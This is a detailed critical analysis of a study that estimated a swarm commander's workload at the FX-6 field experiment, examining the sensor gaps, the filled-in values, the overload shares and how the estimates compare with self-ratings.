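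*M* is the sum of the measured components, and *F* is the sum of the values filled in for missing ones. The number 70.4 is the highest total in a workload model the group built for an earlier laboratory task. An estimate of 60 therefore corresponds to a sum of about 42.2 (0.6 × 70.4), and an estimate of 25 to a sum of 17.6.

As an invented example, suppose that a commander is directing a large launch. The networks give 14 for cognitive workload, 2 for auditory, 3 for speech and 6 for physical, so *M* is 25. There is no eye tracker, so the researchers fill in 15 for visual workload:

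100 × (25 + 15) / 70.4 = 56.8

The result is just inside the normal range. The researchers could not measure visual workload, so they used a value of 15. The estimate would have been 35.5 without visual workload, and 63.9, which is overload, if its value had been 20.

The filled-in value also makes up a larger share of the total when the commander is doing little. In the example, it is 15 of 40 units, but if *M* fell to 5, it would be 15 of 20.

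### The laboratory task behind the networks

The networks came from Heard and colleagues' work on SAHRTA, a system that monitors a person's workload and takes over tasks or changes how it communicates when the load is too high. They tested it with a version of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which simulates supervising one remotely piloted aircraft.

Participants had four jobs. They kept a moving dot centered with a joystick, reset lights and gauges that went out of range, managed fuel levels by switching pumps on and off, and answered radio requests to change frequency. Each job had its own monitor, and the researchers placed the monitors so that nobody could see more than two at a time, which made participants walk between them.

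Eighteen people with an average age of about 25 each completed a trial of 52.5 minutes. The workload changed every seven and a half minutes. Ten of them worked without SAHRTA's help, with these average results:

| | Underload | Normal load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick task | Automatic | Alternating | Manual |
| Lights or gauges out of range per minute | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Radio requests per minute | Up to 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 or more |
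| Estimated workload before scaling | 9.8 | 28.7 | 44.0 |
| Same estimate on the FX-6 scale | 14 | 41 | 63 |
| Task performance, from 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The fifth row applies the FX-6 formula to the laboratory results. The FX-6 overload threshold of 60 is just below the average score for someone dealing with twenty alarms a minute, a joystick and constant radio calls. People performed clearly worse under those conditions than under normal load.

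The threshold is fairly strict. The laboratory estimates in the overload periods had a standard deviation of 5.1 before scaling. If that figure describes the spread of individual estimates, roughly a third of them would have fallen below 42.2 and counted as normal load, even though the researchers had designed the task to overload people.

Adams and colleagues also note that their threshold matches the one in IMPRINT Pro, the modeling tool they used to train the networks. The match may be less meaningful than it looks, because IMPRINT Pro appears to apply its threshold to the unscaled sum, and an unscaled 60 would be 85 on the FX-6 scale.

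### Training against a model

IMPRINT Pro predicts workload from a description of the task. A researcher lists each activity, sets when it starts and stops, and gives it a value for each component of workload. For example, simple speech counts as 2 on the speech scale and a conversation as 4. The tool then adds up the values of all the activities in progress. It has separate scales for large movements, fine movements and touch, which Adams's group combined into physical workload.

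Such a model is fixed before the task begins. It describes what a person is expected to be doing and does not change if they fall behind.

Adams's group used these predictions both to train the networks and to check them. Good agreement therefore shows that a network can use a person's body signals and voice to estimate the workload the researchers had planned, but it is not independent evidence of the person's actual workload. The group did vary the setting in *A Diagnostic Human Workload Assessment Algorithm* (Heard, Heald and colleagues, 2018), which used one experiment where people supervised a system and another where they worked alongside a robot.

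A newer test of the speech component shows the difficulty. Fortune and colleagues trained an improved speech network on recordings of thirty people performing the NASA tasks on one day, then tested it on recordings of the same people from a second day. The correlation between its estimates and IMPRINT Pro's predictions was only 0.09, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.01 in the overload periods.

They then trained the network on 29 people and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until they had tested it on each person once. The typical error was more than three times the average predicted value. It fell to about a quarter of that average when they kept only the moments when the model and a voice detector agreed on whether the person was speaking.

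Fortune and colleagues attribute much of the error to IMPRINT Pro. Its estimates were based on people answering each radio call at a set time and for a set duration, but some answered late, missed the call or thought aloud. This explanation is plausible, but if the estimates were wrong, they are not a sound standard for measuring the network's error. The researchers think the selected moments reflect that error more accurately, but they acknowledge that selecting them artificially inflates the correlations.

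Speech can add at most 4 units to the total in SAHRTA, so a poor speech estimate alone has little effect on the total. The larger concern is that the other networks were trained on predictions of the same kind.

### What the team switched off

The laboratory networks had three extra inputs for the cognitive, physical and auditory demands of the current task. These inputs depended on what the participant was doing, which SAHRTA inferred from the last control used, such as the joystick.

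The CCAST team had no comparable way to identify the commander's current task, so it set all three inputs to zero at FX-6. Adams and colleagues describe this as an option for unfamiliar environments, but also say information about the task improves accuracy. Heard and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2020, calling these inputs "required for accurate workload estimates".

Setting the inputs to zero could raise or lower an estimate, depending on how the networks had learned to use those inputs. The team had no model of the commander's job to check the effect against. Building one would have been hard because each shift's work changed with the weather, the enemy and the radio network.

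### Visual workload

Visual workload was the most serious gap in the measurements. The commander's job was largely to watch a crowded virtual town, and Adams and colleagues expected vision to contribute heavily to total workload. Their eye tracker did not fit under the headset. The team discussed buying a different headset but gave this low priority.

They filled the gap with the average visual workload from the model of the NASA tasks. This kept the visual component constant throughout FX-6, whether the commander was following eighty aircraft or waiting for a network restart. As a result, the workload estimate is too low when the commander is visually busy, which hides overload, and too high when there is little to see, which hides underload.

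This could matter a lot, because visual workload presumably made up about half of the total in SAHRTA's results for the overload periods. The four components that the paper lists add up to 22.4 of the total of 44.0, which would leave 21.7 units for visual workload.

Data from 14:40 on 18 November allow a rough estimate of the values that the researchers filled in for vision and speech at FX-6. CCAST's two commanders had no contact with their vehicles at that time, and the western commander's estimates for cognitive and physical workload were close to the bottom of their scales. The overall estimate was still 33.6, equivalent to a sum of 23.7. Going by the component ranges in SAHRTA, the measured components contributed only about 6 units to that sum, so the filled-in values must have contributed the other 18 or so.

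Those 18 units equal about 25 points on the final scale, which is the underload threshold, so the method could hardly have detected underload in that shift, however idle the commander was. Speech can supply at most 4 units, so the visual value must have been around 14 units or more, which is at least 20 points in every shift.

If a commander's eyes were as busy as those of the overloaded laboratory participants, the visual value should have been 21.7 units. Filling in a value of 14 to 18 instead would make the workload estimate 5 to 11 points too low, so a commander with an estimate in the low or middle fifties might have been overloaded.

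The scale's maximum total is also uncertain. SAHRTA gives it as 62, not 70.4, and dividing by 62 would raise every FX-6 estimate by about 14%. The higher maximum is more plausible, because 62 would leave only 20 units for visual workload, less than the average that SAHRTA's own results imply for the overload periods.

### Missing speech and noise readings

The researchers had no usable speech data for six of the twelve shifts they analyzed. On 11 November, when they collected sensor data in four shifts, the microphone system was missing a component. On 12 November, the experimenter made a mistake, and on 18 November, the system recorded only two minutes of the final shift.

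They again filled in a model average, which understates the workload of a commander who is talking constantly and overstates the workload of a silent one. Because the range is 4 units, a value near the middle could be wrong by about 2 units, or 3 points on the final scale. That could change the classification of an estimate close to 60 but not of most others.

The noise meter failed in every shift because a factory setting made it stop recording. It got no good readings in seven shifts. In the other five, it got a total of 35,562, which was 21.9% of the readings it should have produced.

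The researchers replaced each missing reading with a random number drawn from a bell curve with the same average (60.8 decibels, about as loud as normal conversation) and spread (6.0 decibels) as the good readings. They kept each number between the lowest and highest levels they had recorded.

These substitutes have a realistic overall level but are unrelated to events in the room, so a shouted warning and a silence produce the same kind of numbers. In the final shift, the auditory estimate stayed between 50 and 59 out of 100 at all ten moments the paper reports, including the one when the commanders had lost contact with their vehicles.

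Random numbers also vary more from one reading to the next than real sound usually does. The networks used changes in the noise level, so the random numbers may have raised the estimates, but nobody has tested this. The auditory component is too small for the error to matter much. The cognitive component also uses noise and can contribute up to 22 units, so it could distort the total more.

### When stress looks like exercise

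The estimate of physical workload depends mainly on heart rate and breathing rate, which can both rise when a person is tense. On 16 November, seconds before the commander launched the swarm in front of DARPA's guests, the estimate was 61 out of 100. The commander rated physical workload at 2 out of 7 and stress at 6. Adams and colleagues conclude that the commander was not moving enough to justify such a high estimate.

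Their explanation fits some moments better than others. At 10:12, the commander gave the same stress rating, but the physical estimate was only 18. The difference between the two physical estimates amounts to about 5 units, or 7 points on the overall scale. A racing heart could therefore push an estimate over the overload threshold even if the commander had no more work to do.

Adams and colleagues also point to a high physical estimate at 11:20 that day, but it should probably be discounted. The cognitive, speech and physical values for 11:20 match those for 10:20 to the second decimal place, yet the overall estimate is almost 9 points lower. At least some of the values were probably copied by mistake.

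The workload estimate can also be too low, because a chest strap registers little of the fine hand and finger movement needed to use the controllers. The commanders wore Myo armbands to capture this movement, but the algorithm could not yet use the armband data.

### The case for using the estimates

Adams and colleagues were aware of most of these limitations. They chose the NASA task because it was the closest match among the tasks they had trained networks for. They also argue that using a model average for the visual component is better than leaving it out, which would underestimate the total workload. Assuming maximum visual workload would be just as unrealistic, because all components are very unlikely to be overloaded at once.

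The researchers expected the separate components to limit the effect of stress, because heart rate is an input to only two of the networks and the slope features let the networks respond to changes as well as to high values. The cognitive estimates seemed less sensitive to stress than the physical ones.

Their main argument is that the workload estimates followed the commander's work. The estimates rose when the commander prepared orders or dealt with faults, and fell when there was nothing to do. This is good evidence that the algorithm could detect changes within a shift, even with a constant visual component.

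It is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate in absolute terms. Estimates that were always too low by the same amount would still show when workload was rising, but they could not reliably show when it had reached a particular level. This matters for the share of time that a commander spent in overload, which is calculated by counting the estimates above a fixed threshold.

### Eye tracking after FX-6

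Adams's group has since worked on the gap in estimating visual workload. *Uncertainty-Aware Visual Workload Estimation for Human-Robot Teams* (Bhagat Smith, Toribio and Adams, 2023) compared two machine learning methods for estimating it in people who moved around while supervising. The method that accounted for its own uncertainty did better.

In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), participants wore an eye tracker during another version of the NASA task. The researchers estimated visual workload from pupil size, blinks, and how the eyes moved and rested. They also used pupil size and blinks to estimate cognitive workload, so that estimate depended less on heart measurements. The training values, which the paper calls "pseudo ground truth", still came from IMPRINT Pro.

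*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of drone delivery, comes closer to what FX-6 needed. Researchers built an IMPRINT Pro model of the job of a pilot in command at the delivery company Wing and recorded where the pilots looked on their displays. CCAST had no model of its commander's job and did not track the commander's eyes.

In *Estimating Workload for Supervisory Human-Robot Teams*, Bhagat Smith and Adams (2026) have also begun to examine meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new situation from a small amount of data. This could be useful for estimating swarm commanders' workload, since there may never be enough commanders to provide the data needed to train a network from scratch.

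Eye-tracking data would also be difficult to interpret, because pupils react to light as well as effort. For *GAZELOAD*, Karbouj, Gaaloul and Krüger (2026) recorded brightness alongside eye movements while people worked with industrial robots, so that other researchers could study the effect of lighting. In a headset, the brightness would change whenever the commander turned toward a different part of the virtual town.

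### How the commanders rated themselves

The researchers also collected self-ratings, which did not depend on the sensors. About every ten minutes, the experimenter asked the commander to rate stress, fatigue and each of the five workload components from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). After a while, the experimenter only had to say the commander's name and a word such as "cognitive", which kept the interruption short.

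Adams and colleagues converted the answers to a scale of 1 to 100. Each step on the original scale is worth 16.5 points, so a 3 becomes 34 and a 4 becomes 50.5. A commander who feels slightly busier must either give the same answer or choose one that scores 16.5 points higher.

The table gives the weights the two commanders assigned to the components after FX-6. Commander 1 took the western side on 18 November. The last column gives the most each component can add to the algorithm's total, according to SAHRTA.

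| Component | Commander 1's weight | Commander 2's weight | Algorithm's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 25% | 40% | 22 units |
| Visual | 35% | 20% | Not listed |
| Speech | 20% | 15% | 4 units |
| Auditory | 15% | 10% | 4 units |
| Physical | 5% | 15% | 12 units |

To obtain an overall self-rating, the researchers multiplied each component's rating by its weight and added the results. Just before the launch on 16 November, Commander 2 rated physical workload at 18 and the other four components at 34, which gives:

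0.85 × 34 + 0.15 × 18 = 31.6

The self-rating and the algorithm's estimate both run to 100, but they weight the components differently. Speech and hearing make up 35% of Commander 1's self-rating but can contribute at most 8 of 70.4 units, or 11%, in the algorithm. A commander who is busy talking and listening could therefore report a large increase in workload while the estimate barely changes. The two scores should rise and fall together to some extent, but a 50 on one scale is not equivalent to a 50 on the other.

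Self-ratings can also miss the busiest moments. On 17 November, the commander's estimated workload reached the overload range at about 12:40, when a rating was due, but the experimenter did not obtain one because of a distraction.

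## What the workload measurements found

At FX-6, the commanders' estimated workload was in the normal range for about 97% of the time that the sensors covered. Adams and colleagues obtained 12,181 usable estimates from twelve shifts, eight in the mock town at Fort Campbell and four in the hotel conference room, where the team used only virtual vehicles. Of these estimates, 377 reached the overload threshold. None fell to the underload threshold, but the fixed value for visual workload made underload almost impossible to detect.

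The paper reports an overload share of 3.19%, calculated by dividing the 377 overload estimates by the 11,804 estimates in the normal range. Overload made up 3.1% of all usable estimates. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours. The twelve shifts were scheduled to last 22.5 hours in total, so about a quarter of that time has no usable estimates.

| Shift (November 2021) | Commander | Real vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Average estimate | Share in overload | Average self-rating |
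|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 80 | 45.3 | 0.9% | 28.1 |
| 11th, 15:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 26 | 51.9 | 9.5% | 22.1 |
| 11th, 16:30 (hotel) | 2 | 0 | 26 | 47.7 | 0% | 28.1 |
| 11th, 18:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 17, then 93 | 44.2 | 0% | 31.9 |
| 12th, 08:30 | 2 | 55 | 25 | 48.7 | 3.3% | 36.6 |
| 13th, 14:30 | 1 | 74 | 20 | 44.4 | 2.2% | 35.2 |
| 14th, 08:00 | 1 | 93, then 0 | 118, then 80 | 43.1 | 0.5% | 37.2 |
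| 16th, 10:00 | 2 | 91 | 30 | 50.5 | 7.7% | 43.9 |
| 17th, 12:00 | 2 | 118 planned, later 81 | 30 to 125 | 50.3 | 6.1% | 32.7 |
| 17th, 14:00 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 41.7 | 0% | 27.4 |
| 18th, 10:00 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 48.4 | 2.3% | 28.7 |
| 18th, 13:30 | 1, sharing with 2 | 140 | 50 | 42.2 | 0% | 37.5 |

The vehicle counts come from the briefings before each shift, so they can include vehicles that never took part. For 12 and 14 November, the paper's totals for real vehicles are slightly higher than the sum of the ground vehicles and aircraft it lists.

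Commander 2 was in overload for 4.8% of the estimates and Commander 1 for 1.7%. Much of the difference comes from Commander 2's shifts on 16 November and at midday on 17 November, which produced 203 of the 377 overload estimates. But Commander 2's estimates were also higher in a quieter shift, averaging 48.4 with 27 vehicles on the morning of 18 November, while Commander 1's had averaged 41.7 with 31 vehicles the previous afternoon. The commanders' jobs may have differed, or their bodies may have responded differently.

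Overload came mostly in bursts. Three episodes on 16 and 17 November, each lasting between two and just over four minutes, account for about 120 of the 377 overload estimates. Adams said in an interview with Oregon State University that high workload lasted three to five minutes and then subsided. She contrasted this with sustained overload, which would tire a commander quickly and make it harder to run the swarm safely.

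The shift with the most data was on 14 November, when the sensors recorded Commander 1 for about three hours. Only 12 workload estimates, one minute's worth, were in overload. Commander 1's fatigue ratings averaged 52 out of 100 that morning, the highest of any shift. Commander 2 also reported physical fatigue near the end of shifts longer than three hours and thought that sitting down would have helped.

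The overload share depends heavily on the accuracy of the estimates. A rough model that treats each shift's estimates as a bell curve with the published average and spread predicts 391 overload estimates, close to the actual 377. If the fixed visual value made every estimate 5 points too low, correcting the error in this model would put about 12% of them in overload, and an 11-point correction would put about 37% there. Errors of 5 to 11 points assume that the commanders' eyes were as busy as those of the overloaded laboratory participants, which could have been true during large launches but not for every minute of every shift.

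### The launch in front of visitors

On 16 November, the CCAST team wanted to launch every working vehicle at once and keep the swarm busy for half an hour while DARPA's guests watched. Commander 2 rated stress at 7 out of 7 about fifteen minutes before the 10:00 launch.

The estimated workload spiked at about 10:03, when the commander began composing orders to free blocked aircraft and send out more vehicles. It reached 70.2 at 10:07, the highest estimate of the experiment, while the commander was working out which aircraft were blocked, finished or neutralized.

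The workload rose again between 10:17 and 10:19 as the commander queued orders for aircraft that would soon be ready to take off. The commander issued fourteen tactics between 10:19 and 10:20, then tried to command larger groups, which caused more blockages while the enemy was reducing the number of active vehicles. The longest overload in front of the visitors lasted 2 minutes and 10 seconds, between 10:23 and 10:25.

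Most of the guests left at 10:35. By then, the commander had deployed 74 different vehicles, many of them more than once.

| | Until 10:35 | After 10:35 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 432 | 1,216 |
| Average estimate | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| Estimates in overload | 70 (16.2%) | 57 (4.7%) |
| Average stress rating | 83.5 for most of the period | 52.3 |

The commander was in overload more than three times as often while the visitors were watching. However, the team had planned an unusually intense half hour for them, so the visitors' effect on stress cannot be separated from the effect of the extra work.

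The longest overload of the shift came after the visitors had left. It lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, from 10:43 to 10:46, and the workload estimate stayed between 60.4 and 64.5. The commander was checking the state of the swarm at the time, not directing a large launch.

Stress or fatigue may have exaggerated this overload. The estimate for physical workload at 10:43 was 63 out of 100, which Adams and colleagues consider too high for someone moving so little, and eight minutes later it was 23. Physical workload can add at most 12 units to the total, so using the later value would lower the overall estimate at 10:43 from 61 to about 54, well inside the normal range.

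The second phase of the plan caused little overload. Sending out groups of seven aircraft at about 10:54 produced 30 seconds of overload, with workload peaking at 62.5. Between 11:19 and 11:22, the commander gave various tasks to ground vehicles, usually one to four at a time, and only four of the 48 workload estimates were in overload.

### Overload with few vehicles flying

The longest overload in any shift happened the next day, 17 November, when almost nothing was flying. The team had planned to use 118 real vehicles, but the wind was gusting to 28 miles per hour and the LTE network kept failing.

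| Time | Event | Estimated workload |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:30 | The crew repeatedly restarts the network, and no vehicles leave | 51 at 12:20 |
| 12:38 | The commander sends two UAVs on a test flight | 45 at 12:34 |
| 12:40 | The commander fixes I3, which is not showing the order | Overload |
| 12:44–12:48 | The team restarts the software with 30 virtual vehicles, but the commander still has trouble sending orders | Average 65, peak 69.6 |
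| 13:00–13:01 | Three signals send virtual vehicles to the west, east and center of town | 49 at 13:00 |
| 13:08–13:18 | After another restart, the plan and new orders put more than 100 virtual vehicles to work | Mostly normal; 51 at 13:10 |
| 13:31–13:37 | Real vehicles launch, but their positions are missing from I3 and Solos start to fall | Elevated |
| 13:46–13:47 | Ground vehicles do not respond, and the commander discusses them with the team leader | Overload |

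The overload that began at 12:44 lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and accounted for about 51 of the shift's 76 overload estimates. The cognitive component was at an overload level throughout, and the speech component often was too. These levels fit the commander's task at the time, which was composing orders for individual vehicles and trying to send them through a failing system.

Half an hour later, the same commander was commanding more than 100 virtual vehicles, and the workload estimate mostly stayed in the normal range. Three signals had been enough to send vehicles to every part of the town. A working system with over a hundred vehicles was apparently easier to handle than a faulty one with thirty. However, the comparison is biased toward the larger swarm because CCAST's virtual vehicles always carried out their orders and could not become blocked.

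Commander 2's self-ratings do not show the longest overload. The next rating came at 12:50, two minutes after the overload ended, when the workload estimate had already fallen to 44. The commander rated stress at 2 out of 7, and the overall self-rating was 30 out of 100.

### What the commanders found hard

After FX-6, Adams and colleagues asked the commanders whether overload had ever prevented them from keeping up their effort or performance. Commander 1 described feeling "red lined" when they had to keep composing tactics and could not trust the dispatcher to choose the vehicles. Commander 2 did not recall reaching such a point, although 70% of the overload estimates were theirs.

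In Oregon State University's interview, Adams says she asked the commanders whether they had ever felt unable to continue, and they said no. Her account is compatible with Commander 1's answer, since someone can feel stretched to the limit and still carry on, but it leaves out the difficulty Commander 1 described.

Choosing vehicles by hand was a problem for both commanders. One said that losing automatic selection left the commanders "stuck in the mud", with no attention to spare for higher-level tasks. Commander 1's clearest example of overload was the instruction to launch only the virtual quadcopters from a mixed swarm.

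Adams and colleagues connect this example with the 13 November shift, when the team was testing technology from outside contributors. That shift had only 25 overload estimates, covering about two minutes. The hotel shift at 15:00 on 11 November had 72, but Commander 1 did not mention it as an example of overload.

Placing waypoints required the commander to predict what the route planner would do. The planner might discard points that were too close together, keep a ground vehicle on the roads or send it around the edge of town. Commander 2 also found it hard to maneuver ground vehicles into Bluetooth range of an artifact without losing the vehicles.

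Commander 1's other example of overload was **stale telemetry** (out-of-date reports of the vehicles' positions) during the period when the team was "flying blind". Automatic selection could not solve this problem because the dispatcher chose vehicles using the same outdated positions.

**Interruptions** from teammates, which both commanders mentioned, added the effort of switching between the virtual town and the room.

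Mission plans took much less work. Commander 1 described them as "fairly low workload", though anxiety was high at the start because a mistake with one signal could have serious consequences. Adams says in the interview that workload rose while a commander prepared a new order and dropped once it had gone out, but that she saw no real change when the commander released a plan.

The debrief also suggests that practice and better tools made the commanders' job easier. Commander 1 thought deployments became easier after 16 November, partly because the team had added tools that simplified orders. Commander 2 felt less stressed after the visitors' day but thought the workload was at most slightly lower, since the team was still adding vehicles and capabilities. Both commanders' self-ratings fell after that day, although Commander 2's longest estimated overload came the day after.

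### Comparing the estimates with the self-ratings

The average estimate was higher than the average self-rating in every shift. The two scales weight the components differently, so this gap alone is not evidence of error. But if both measure workload, they should at least tend to be high in the same shifts.

They did not. Across the twelve shifts, the correlation between the average estimates and average self-ratings is −0.11.

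The hotel shift at 15:00 on 11 November, with 26 virtual vehicles, had the highest average workload estimate and the largest share of overload, but Commander 1 gave it the lowest of the twelve self-ratings. Leaving out this shift raises the correlation between the estimates and the self-ratings to 0.21, which is still weak.

The estimate for that shift is particularly uncertain because the team had no usable speech or noise readings, and the chest strap supplied the only real measurements. The self-rating is also uncertain because it appears to come from just three sets of answers. Scores of 1, 18 and 34, for example, reproduce the published average and spread for cognitive workload. Adams and colleagues do not describe what happened during the shift, so readers cannot tell which measure was more accurate.

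The commanders' self-ratings and the algorithm's estimates disagreed beyond this one shift. On average, commanders rated their workload higher during the shifts in town, with real vehicles, than during the hotel shifts (35 against 28), but the algorithm's estimates were lower in town (46 against 48).

The correlation also differs between the commanders. For Commander 2's five shifts, it is 0.73, so the two measures tended to rise and fall together. For Commander 1's seven shifts, it is −0.70, or −0.17 without the 15:00 hotel shift. With so few shifts, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance.

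The pattern is no clearer within individual shifts. The correlation between the paired values is about −0.6 for the thirteen ratings on 16 November, 0.5 for the ten ratings at midday on 17 November, and 0.1 for the two-commander shift.

### Why the two measures might disagree

The ratings may be part of the problem. On 16 November, Commander 2 rated cognitive workload 4 out of 7 in eleven of the thirteen rounds, while the cognitive estimate for those rounds ranged from 38 to 58. A seven-point scale may have been too coarse to capture such changes.

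Fatigue may also have affected the ratings. Commander 2's fatigue rose from 18 to 67 during that shift. The overall self-ratings rose from an average of 40 for the first three to 49 for the last three, although the estimated workload had fallen. A tired person may find the same task more demanding, which would be a real increase in workload if workload depends on the resources a person has left.

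Experts may also understate their workload. *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* notes that skilled operators can be reluctant to admit a task was too demanding, so they may rate their workload low even when their performance and body signals indicate it was high. CCAST's commanders had helped build the system they were testing. According to Oregon State University's interview, Adams, one of the project's leaders, collected their ratings herself. This could have encouraged low ratings, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

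Other explanations concern the body signals. In *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task*, Dias, Michael and colleagues (2026) studied 72 US Air Force clinicians during 26 simulated medical flights. The clinicians wore chest straps during five minutes of seated rest and then while treating simulated patients for 10 or 30 minutes. Afterward, they rated their workload.

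All three heart measures changed between rest and work, but only RMSSD was significantly related to the clinicians' ratings of mental demand and time pressure, and only after Dias and colleagues adjusted it for each person's resting value. RMSSD measures how much the interval between heartbeats varies from one beat to the next. It tended to be lower when clinicians reported higher demand.

Adams and colleagues describe no such adjustment for resting values at FX-6. A missing adjustment could help explain differences between the commanders, or between one commander's shifts on different days. It explains disagreements within a shift less well, because a fixed resting value would raise or lower all of that day's readings together.

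Heart measures can also fail to reflect changes that people notice. In a multitasking experiment described in *HRV-Based Multimodal Physiological Signal Monitoring Using Wearable Biosensors in Human–Computer Interaction*, participants under high load took longer to finish and reported more mental demand, effort and frustration than those under lower load, but their heart rate variability did not differ significantly. Heart rate variability was one of the main inputs to the cognitive estimate at FX-6.

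A workload estimate at FX-6 might also partly reflect what the commander had been doing a few minutes earlier. In one laboratory trial, Heard, Baskaran and Adams (2022), in *Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions*, held each workload level for five minutes because body signals take about that long to show a change. At FX-6, the commander's work could change within seconds, and even the longest overload lasted less than five minutes.

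Measures of mental workload often disagree in this way. The survey *Human Mental Workload* concludes that no single reliable and valid measure seems to exist yet, and that self-ratings, performance and body signals each capture only part of workload. The mismatch with self-ratings therefore does not prove that the FX-6 estimates were wrong, but it leaves them without the simplest independent confirmation.

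Adams and colleagues instead base their case on how the estimates followed events. In the two-commander shift, for example, the estimates were low while the western commander was only waiting for the mission plan, even though that commander's self-rating had gone up. Here the estimate seems the better guide to how much the commander was doing.

The researchers explained the peaks after seeing them, which weakens these otherwise persuasive examples. A shift contains so many orders and faults that some event usually falls near a peak. The team logged the number of tactics, blockages and active vehicles for every minute, but the paper gives no correlations between these counts and the workload estimates. In a stricter test, someone would have marked the busiest minutes from the logs and video without seeing the estimates, then checked whether the algorithm identified the same ones.

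### Does a larger swarm create more work?

The number of vehicles explains little of the variation in workload between shifts at FX-6. Commander 1's average workload estimate was highest in a shift with 26 virtual vehicles and lowest in one with 31 real vehicles. The commander's averages for shifts with roughly eighty or more vehicles fell between these two.

Commander 2's estimates fit the expected pattern slightly better, averaging 47.7 with 26 vehicles, 48.4 with 27, 48.7 with 80 and 50.5 with 121. The increase is small, less than 3 points for more than four times as many vehicles, and it cannot be attributed to swarm size alone because Commander 2 directed the largest of these swarms in front of visitors.

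*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), an earlier survey, notes that larger swarms can increase workload, but that workload can stay constant if people use methods designed for groups instead of controlling each robot. It cites work in which the number of instructions did not change significantly with swarm size. This agrees with what CCAST's commanders said about the difference between automatic and manual selection.

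Swarm size can also change during a mission, as it did when CCAST's aircraft were neutralized and revived in batches. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect people watching a swarm.

In each trial, online participants watched a seven-second clip of simulated drones in four colors flying across a map. One drone disappeared after two to four seconds. At the end, participants reported its color and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones could stay the same or change from one clip to the next.

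| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 18 |
| Swarm sizes | 4 to 20, in steps of 2 | 8 to 24, in steps of 4 |
| Changes between clips | 0 or 2 drones | 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 drones |
| Times each change appeared | 4 | 3 |
| Clips per person, without the warm-up | 100 | 75 |

The researchers compared each rating with ratings for a swarm of the same size that had not grown or shrunk. For example, they could compare the workload of watching 12 drones after watching 10, 12 or 14.

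Workload was usually the same as or lower than in the comparison after an increase of two drones, and the same or higher after a decrease of two. Hunt and colleagues call the latter effect "workload residue", in which some of the earlier strain remained even though people had fewer drones to watch. Accuracy barely changed.

When the number of drones changed by four, workload followed a similar pattern, although the lingering effect after decreases was less consistent. With changes of eight, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases, while the differences in workload began to disappear, and with changes of twelve those differences were gone. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh, which removes the effect of the previous clip.

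That explanation does not quite match their original hypothesis. They had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the comparison value, but the differences shrank. They still regard the hypothesis as supported, partly because participants described large jumps as surprising or stressful. The accuracy results fit the prediction better than the workload ratings do. The paper gives no significance tests for these patterns, and each study had fewer than twenty participants.

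If workload residue occurs in the field, losing a few vehicles might not immediately reduce a commander's workload. But the results can't be applied directly to 16 November, when CCAST lost dozens of aircraft within minutes. The online participants never watched more than 24 drones, and they did not have to find out why one had disappeared or send a replacement.

Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that software could do most of the monitoring and that an operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The commander was doing this kind of work during CCAST's longest overloads, when he or she was accounting for missing aircraft or trying to get orders through a failing network.

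## Testing the claim that one person can control a hundred robots

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but word the claim in several ways. In the abstract, they write that the commander managed to "successfully complete the missions", then conclude that one person can "deploy a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots to conduct real-world missions". In the discussion, they say that a person can "supervise" a mixed swarm as it carries out "mission relevant tasks".

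Each version of the claim needs different evidence. A log of orders and vehicle positions can show that the commander deployed the swarm, which means getting it out of the launch area and giving it work. Supervising the swarm also requires the commander to understand what the vehicles are doing. Completing a mission requires a result, such as a secured target.

The researchers at FX-6 measured the commanders' workload, stress and fatigue, but not how well they understood the state of the swarm. Taranta and colleagues write that RISE's operator maintained "sufficient situation awareness", but they report no test of it at FX-6. Either team could have blanked the display at random moments and asked the commander how many vehicles were in a certain street, or which ones had stopped. On 16 November, Commander 2's longest overload came while the commander was working out how many vehicles were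 active, neutralized or short of power, so the commander did not always have this information ready.

### Counting the robots

A count of the swarm can include every vehicle in the launch area, every vehicle that set out at least once, or only those active at a given moment. It can also include virtual vehicles. The 16 November shift shows how much the choice matters:

| What the count includes | Vehicles |
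|---|---|
| Real vehicles in the launch area | 91 |
| Different real vehicles deployed in the first 35 minutes | 74 |
| Real vehicles active at once during those 35 minutes | 74 at most |
| Virtual vehicles added later | 30 |
| Different vehicles deployed, real and virtual | 103 |

The third figure follows from the second, since a vehicle that never set out could not have been active. The true peak was probably lower because the simulated enemy soon neutralized many vehicles.

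The total reached 103 only because it included simulated vehicles. The team had 91 real vehicles, so at least 12 must have been virtual. Between 74 and 91 were real.

Adams and colleagues also distinguish between "tasked" and "active" vehicles. A tasked vehicle has an order, but a real one may fail to carry it out and remain on the road.

No other measured shift with a single commander had a hundred real vehicles deployed either. On 14 November, Commander 1 had at most 93. Commander 2 was supposed to have 118 at midday on 17 November but ended up with 81. On the afternoon of 18 November, two commanders shared the 140 vehicles. They deployed 110 different vehicles, of which up to 50 could have been virtual, so they may have deployed as few as 60 real ones between them.

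At FX-4, an earlier experiment, CCAST used up to 50 UAVs and 60 UGVs, and Commander 1 was the only commander. If both maximums came from the same shift, one person commanded 110 real vehicles. However, the workload measurements come only from FX-6.

The difference between 91 and 100 hardly changes what we can learn from the trials about human limits. How many of the available vehicles were active matters more, because a robot waiting for an order or a medic places different demands on the commander from one searching a street.

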